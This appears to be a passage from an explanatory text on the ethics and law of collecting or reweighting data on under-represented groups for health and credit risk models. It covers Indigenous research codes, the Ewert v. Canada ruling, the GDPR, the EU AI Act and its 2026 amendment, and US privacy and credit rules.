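Some Indigenous peoples have written their own rules for researchers. Geneticists and anthropologists have often studied the San of southern Africa, and in 2017 San leaders in South Africa published the San Code of Research Ethics. They complained that genetic researchers had avoided their leaders, and that others had photographed people in their homes without regard for local customs.

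The Code has four values:

- **Respect** covers the community as well as its individual members. Researchers should consult the San before a project starts, involve them at every stage and keep promises to report back.
- **Honesty** requires clear, non-academic language and openness about the project's purpose, funding and possible harms.
- **Justice and fairness** require benefits that actually reach the community. These might be training, or work as translators and research assistants, as well as money.
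- **Care** means that research should meet local needs and improve San lives.

Researchers also have to follow a process that the San Council manages from the first idea to publication. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped write the Code, asked researchers to come in through the door and not the window. The San can refuse to work again with an institution whose researchers break the rules, so the Code has some force even without a court to enforce it.

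The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, deal more directly with what happens to data after collection. They complement the FAIR principles, which ask that data be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all four standards and still harm the people they describe. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles hold that Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and govern how the data are used. People who work with the data should be able to show how they support those peoples, and should give priority to Indigenous rights and wellbeing, including in any future use. Under these principles, the Havasupai would have decided what happened to their blood when the diabetes study ended.

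Both texts rest on Indigenous peoples' right to govern their own affairs. Any hospital could adopt the texts' practical requirements, such as reporting back in plain language. But a patient panel that the hospital chose does not have the authority of a tribal council, and the hospital should not present it as if it did.

### Conditions a hospital could test

These cases and codes suggest seven conditions for asking a group for more data. For each one, someone outside the project should be able to check whether the hospital has met it:

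| Condition | Evidence the hospital should produce |
|---|---|
| Need | An estimate, with its margin of error, of how much new records would improve predictions for the group |
| Less intrusive remedy | Results from reweighting, better use of existing variables and borrowed data |
| Voluntary agreement | Equal care for people who refuse, and a check that people who agree can explain the purpose in their own words |
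| Fair payment | A rate that covers time and expenses, which the group's representatives have reviewed |
| Limited reuse | A list of permitted uses, a deletion date and a body that can reject new uses |
| Benefit returned | A commitment to use the improved model for the group's patients and to publish its error rates for them |
| Option not to build | A result that would stop the project, chosen in advance, and an outsider with the power to stop it |

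Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025), in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, propose a way to check whether more data from a group is needed before recruiting anyone. They retrain a model on existing data, varying the group's share while keeping the total number of records and the base rate constant. If the group's results do not change, raising its share is unlikely to help. A second test varies the number of records from each group.

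In data from Lifelines, a Dutch health study of 167,729 people, predictions of cardiovascular disease for people over 50 improved as their share of the training data rose to about half, then levelled off. The model also worked better for one sex than the other, but changing the mix of men and women in the training data made no difference. Recruiting more people of the sex with worse predictions would therefore burden them and probably not narrow the gap.

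The method does not work for the scarcest groups. Only 1.3% of Lifelines participants, about 2,200 people, were non-Western migrants, compared with nearly 15% of the Dutch population. At the study's overall rate, about 50 of them would have developed cardiovascular disease. Vethman and colleagues concluded that they could not reliably test the effect of ethnicity. A hospital with so little data on a group might reasonably ask for a small pilot sample, with the same protections as for a full one, and ask for more only if the results justify it.

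Three face-matching programs were less accurate for people who use the pronouns she and her, and Xiang and colleagues traced the difference to greater variety in their hairstyles. They suggest that developers could make the programs cope better with different hairstyles, which would be less intrusive than gathering more faces from particular groups. Collecting more data can add to the "hypervisibility" of marginalised people, who may already be under excessive scrutiny. The hospital's equivalent might be to recover existing patients' missing test results, with their permission, before recruiting new patients.

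Using group B's records to improve a model may not be enough to meet the condition about benefits, because the hospital could then sell the model to hospitals that treat hardly anyone from group B. Publishing group B's error rates each year would show whether its patients had benefited. If their false negative rate stayed at 30%, the hospital would have to explain why it still needed their data.

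The last condition matters because people who campaign for better data can take for granted that the model should exist. Vethman and colleagues cite Chasalow and Levy's warning that a focus on representation can distract people from asking whether a technology is desirable at all. If a score's main effect would be to send more investigators to group B's homes, the group's members could reasonably refuse to help make it more accurate.

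If group B refuses to share more data, the hospital still has to treat patients from that group. It could use the model only for people it has evidence the model works for, or show doctors how uncertain group B's scores are. The refusal does not justify using a poor model on the people who refused, or offering them worse care.

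## What does the law allow and require?

The law sometimes requires an organisation to check that a risk model works for an under-represented group. To do this, the organisation needs to know who belongs to the group, but the law also limits recording that information.

### A duty to check

By 2018, Jeffrey Ewert had spent more than 30 years in Canada's federal prisons for murder and attempted murder. Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. In April 2000, he began complaining that the prison service was using assessment tools on Indigenous prisoners without evidence that the tools worked for them. His later lawsuit concerned five tools that estimate psychopathy or the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on people who were not Indigenous. Prison staff considered results from some of the tools when deciding his security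 level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend parole.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled seven to two that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken a law requiring it to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. The service had known since 2000 of doubts about the risk assessment tools it used for Indigenous prisoners, but had done no research to resolve them, although it could have. It had tested some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

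The courts disagreed about what Ewert had to prove. A psychologist, Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound. The Federal Court of Appeal therefore ruled against Ewert, holding that he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court held that he had to show only that the prison service had failed to take reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information.

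This matters a great deal for an under-sampled group, because a shortage of data makes it hard to prove that a tool is inaccurate. A 2013 study suggested that a psychopathy checklist did predict reoffending by Indigenous people, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. If Ewert had needed to prove inaccuracy, a study that found the opposite in an equally small sample would have been just as easy to dismiss.

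The government also argued that a statistical score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, since it only predicts more or less strongly. The majority answered that, in that case, the service had to take steps to rely on scores that predict strongly. The two dissenting judges thought "information" meant facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, so the service only had to record the scores correctly.

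### What the court did not decide

The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, or that using them had no rational connection to predicting reoffending. It did not ban the tools or overturn any decision about Ewert, who would have to challenge those decisions separately. The duty comes from a statute about federal prisons, so it does not bind hospitals or banks.

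To keep using the tools, the service had at least to find out whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and by how much. Depending on the answer, it might then have to modify the tools or stop using them for those prisoners. The service could test a tool on people it had already assessed, provided it knew which of them were Indigenous and what they did after release. The ruling did not require it to recruit anyone else.

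### What the prison service has done since

According to Indigenous Watchdog, the federal prison ombudsman recommended in 2019–20 that the prison service bring in outside experts to test every risk tool it used for Indigenous prisoners. In 2023, the service published studies of its Custody Rating Scale, which helps staff choose a new prisoner's security level. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* and a parallel study of Indigenous women concluded that the scale still had predictive validity for these groups.

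The Custody Rating Scale is not one of the five tools in Ewert's case, however, and the Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) lists no study of those five by the service. Predictive validity is also a limited test, because it usually means only that people with higher scores have worse outcomes. As with the AUC, a scale can pass this test within each group even if the same score means a lower risk for Indigenous prisoners than for others.

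In the Correctional Service of Canada's *Concordance Between the Custody Rating Scale (CRS)*, which covers men admitted from 2013–14 to 2018–19, the scale rated 21% of Indigenous men and 11% of White men as maximum security. Staff made the final decisions and lowered many of these ratings, placing 12% and 7% in maximum security. Indigenous men were still placed there 1.7 times as often as White men. These figures alone cannot show whether the scale overstates Indigenous men's risk, because the groups' actual rates of misconduct or escape may differ.

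The service is preparing guidance to help staff consider a prisoner's Indigenous social history and setting up an advisory circle that includes Indigenous Elders and researchers, according to its progress overview. A recommendation in Indigenous Watchdog's *Annex A* goes further, calling for new classification tools built "from the ground up". Building them could require much more data from Indigenous prisoners, who are in a poor position to refuse. The ombudsman returned to the subject in an annual report in October 2024 (Office of the Correctional Investigator, *Executive Summary*, 2024).

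### Sensitive data in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 9 prohibits organisations from collecting, storing, reusing or otherwise processing certain sensitive data, including data on health, genetics and racial or ethnic origin, unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions that matter most to a hospital are explicit consent, medical care, scientific research with safeguards, and substantial public interest recognised in legislation.

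Each exception is tied to a purpose, so a hospital that recorded patients' ethnicity to plan its interpreting service cannot assume that it may use that data to train a risk model. The GDPR still applies if the hospital replaces names with codes but can link the codes back to patients. The hospital needs an exception both for its medical records and for its record of who belongs to group B. A lender's repayment records are not usually sensitive data in this sense, but its applicants' ethnicity is.

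### Representative data under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring adequate data on each group. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, including credit scores for individuals, programs for prioritising emergency patients, and many medical devices. The data for training and testing these systems must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the systems will be used. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take measures against those biases.

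Article 10 sets no minimum number or share of records for any group. Group B makes up 30% of the hospital's patients but only 10% of its records, which is a warning sign but not automatically a violation. A 30% share of records would not guarantee compliance either, since the group could still have too few records. Developers may meet the standard by combining datasets, so the article does not always require them to collect new data. But the intensive-care studies showed that adding another hospital's data can make predictions worse.

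These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed Article 10 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but kept the requirement for representative data. The position in December 2026 is:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on sensitive data | Now |
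| Permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias | Now |
| Article 10 for listed uses, such as credit scoring and emergency triage | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The original dates for the last two rows were August 2026 and August 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can relax Article 10 for medical devices where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

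### Permission to look for bias

Before the Omnibus, Article 10(5) allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use a system someone else developed. A hospital that buys a risk model can therefore rely on it too. Article 4a adds to the GDPR's requirements and does not replace them. Its conditions have practical consequences for the hospital:

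| Condition | What it means for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | It must show why it needs patients' actual ethnicity |
| Technical limits on reuse, strong security and pseudonymisation | It should store ethnicity under codes, apart from names |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff may see the data |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | It cannot send the data to the model's vendor or another hospital |
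| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It cannot keep the data indefinitely in case they become useful |
| Written reasons | It must record why the processing was necessary |

If several hospitals each had too few group B patients to measure a false negative rate, the ban on sharing would prevent them from using this permission to pool their records. They would need another legal ground, such as consent or the research exception. The deletion rule makes it harder to check each year whether the bias has returned.

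These restrictions matter because a list of patients by ethnicity could do serious harm if it leaked or another agency obtained it. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies advised allowing such processing only where the risk from bias was sufficiently serious, according to Mondaq. The final text covers biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It does not require organisations newly covered by the permission to look for bias.

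### Reusing medical records in the United States

American law often lets a hospital reuse records without asking patients again. The Common Rule, the main set of rules for research on people, applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as systematic work designed to contribute to general knowledge. Training a model only to improve a hospital's own care may fall outside that definition. HIPAA, the health privacy law, also lets hospitals use their patients' records for quality improvement without specific permission.

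The Common Rule does not require consent for research on existing records that cannot readily identify anyone. It also exempts some research on identifiable records, including certain uses that HIPAA already regulates. For other research, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm patients' rights or welfare. However, if a patient refused a hospital's request for broad consent to future research, the board cannot waive that patient's consent.

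HIPAA's simplest method for de-identifying records is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates and small geographic areas. Race and ethnicity are not among them, so a hospital can keep the column it needs to measure errors in group B. But a combination of ethnicity, age and a rare diagnosis might still identify one person in a small group. Deleting the 18 identifiers is not enough if the hospital knows that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data.

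These rules protect patients' identities better than they protect patients' wishes about how their records are used. Researchers could lawfully use anonymous records from group B for a study that most of the group's members would object to, as the Havasupai objected to research on their origins.

### Lenders that may not ask

American credit law limits when lenders can collect group labels. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is a mortgage on the borrower's own home, for which lenders must ask so that regulators can look for discrimination, though applicants may decline to answer. Lenders may also ask when they voluntarily test their own compliance.

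The rule makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect, because a company that offers car loans or credit cards usually has no record of its customers' race. It has to guess their race from surnames and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did.

Guessing who belongs to a group works especially badly when the group is under-sampled. Suppose a lender has records on 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its method correctly labels 80% of group B, but also labels 10% of group A as group B. Of the 1,700 people labelled as group B, 900 belong to group A. If the lender triples the weight of everyone with that label, more than half of the extra weight goes to group A.

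Using the same guesses in an audit would hide much of the problem. Suppose the model misses 10% of defaults in group A and 30% in group B. If both groups default equally often and the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, the audit will show rates of about 10.5% and 19%, a gap of about 9 points instead of 20. Lenders can use probabilities of group membership instead of yes-or-no labels, but the results still depend on assumptions that lenders cannot check without knowing some people's actual race.

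Even a mortgage lender that has recorded an applicant's race may not consider it when deciding on the application. That rules out separate thresholds for each group and models that use race as a predictor. It is less clear whether a lender may use race to weight the training records if the finished model does not use race as an input.

### Both remedies need to know who belongs to the group

Reweighting still raises privacy concerns, even though the hospital does not have to approach anyone new, because group weighting requires knowing the group of every person in the training data. Outcome-balancing weights and fairness constraints require this too, and separate thresholds also require knowing the group of each new patient. The hospital can take group B's population share from a census, but it cannot use the census to tell which of its 10,000 records belong to group B.

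Collecting new data requires knowing people's ethnicity, just as reweighting does, since the hospital has to know whom to invite and when it has enough records. It also involves more of people's medical history. Reweighting may need only ethnicity added to each existing patient's file, but for some people that is the most sensitive fact in it.

Some methods train a model without group labels, for example by giving more weight to whichever patients it predicts badly. The hospital would still need labels in its test data to check whether group B had benefited. It could reduce the intrusion by asking only a random sample of patients to state their ethnicity and using the answers only for testing. But if people who expect worse treatment are less willing to answer, the answers will under-represent them.
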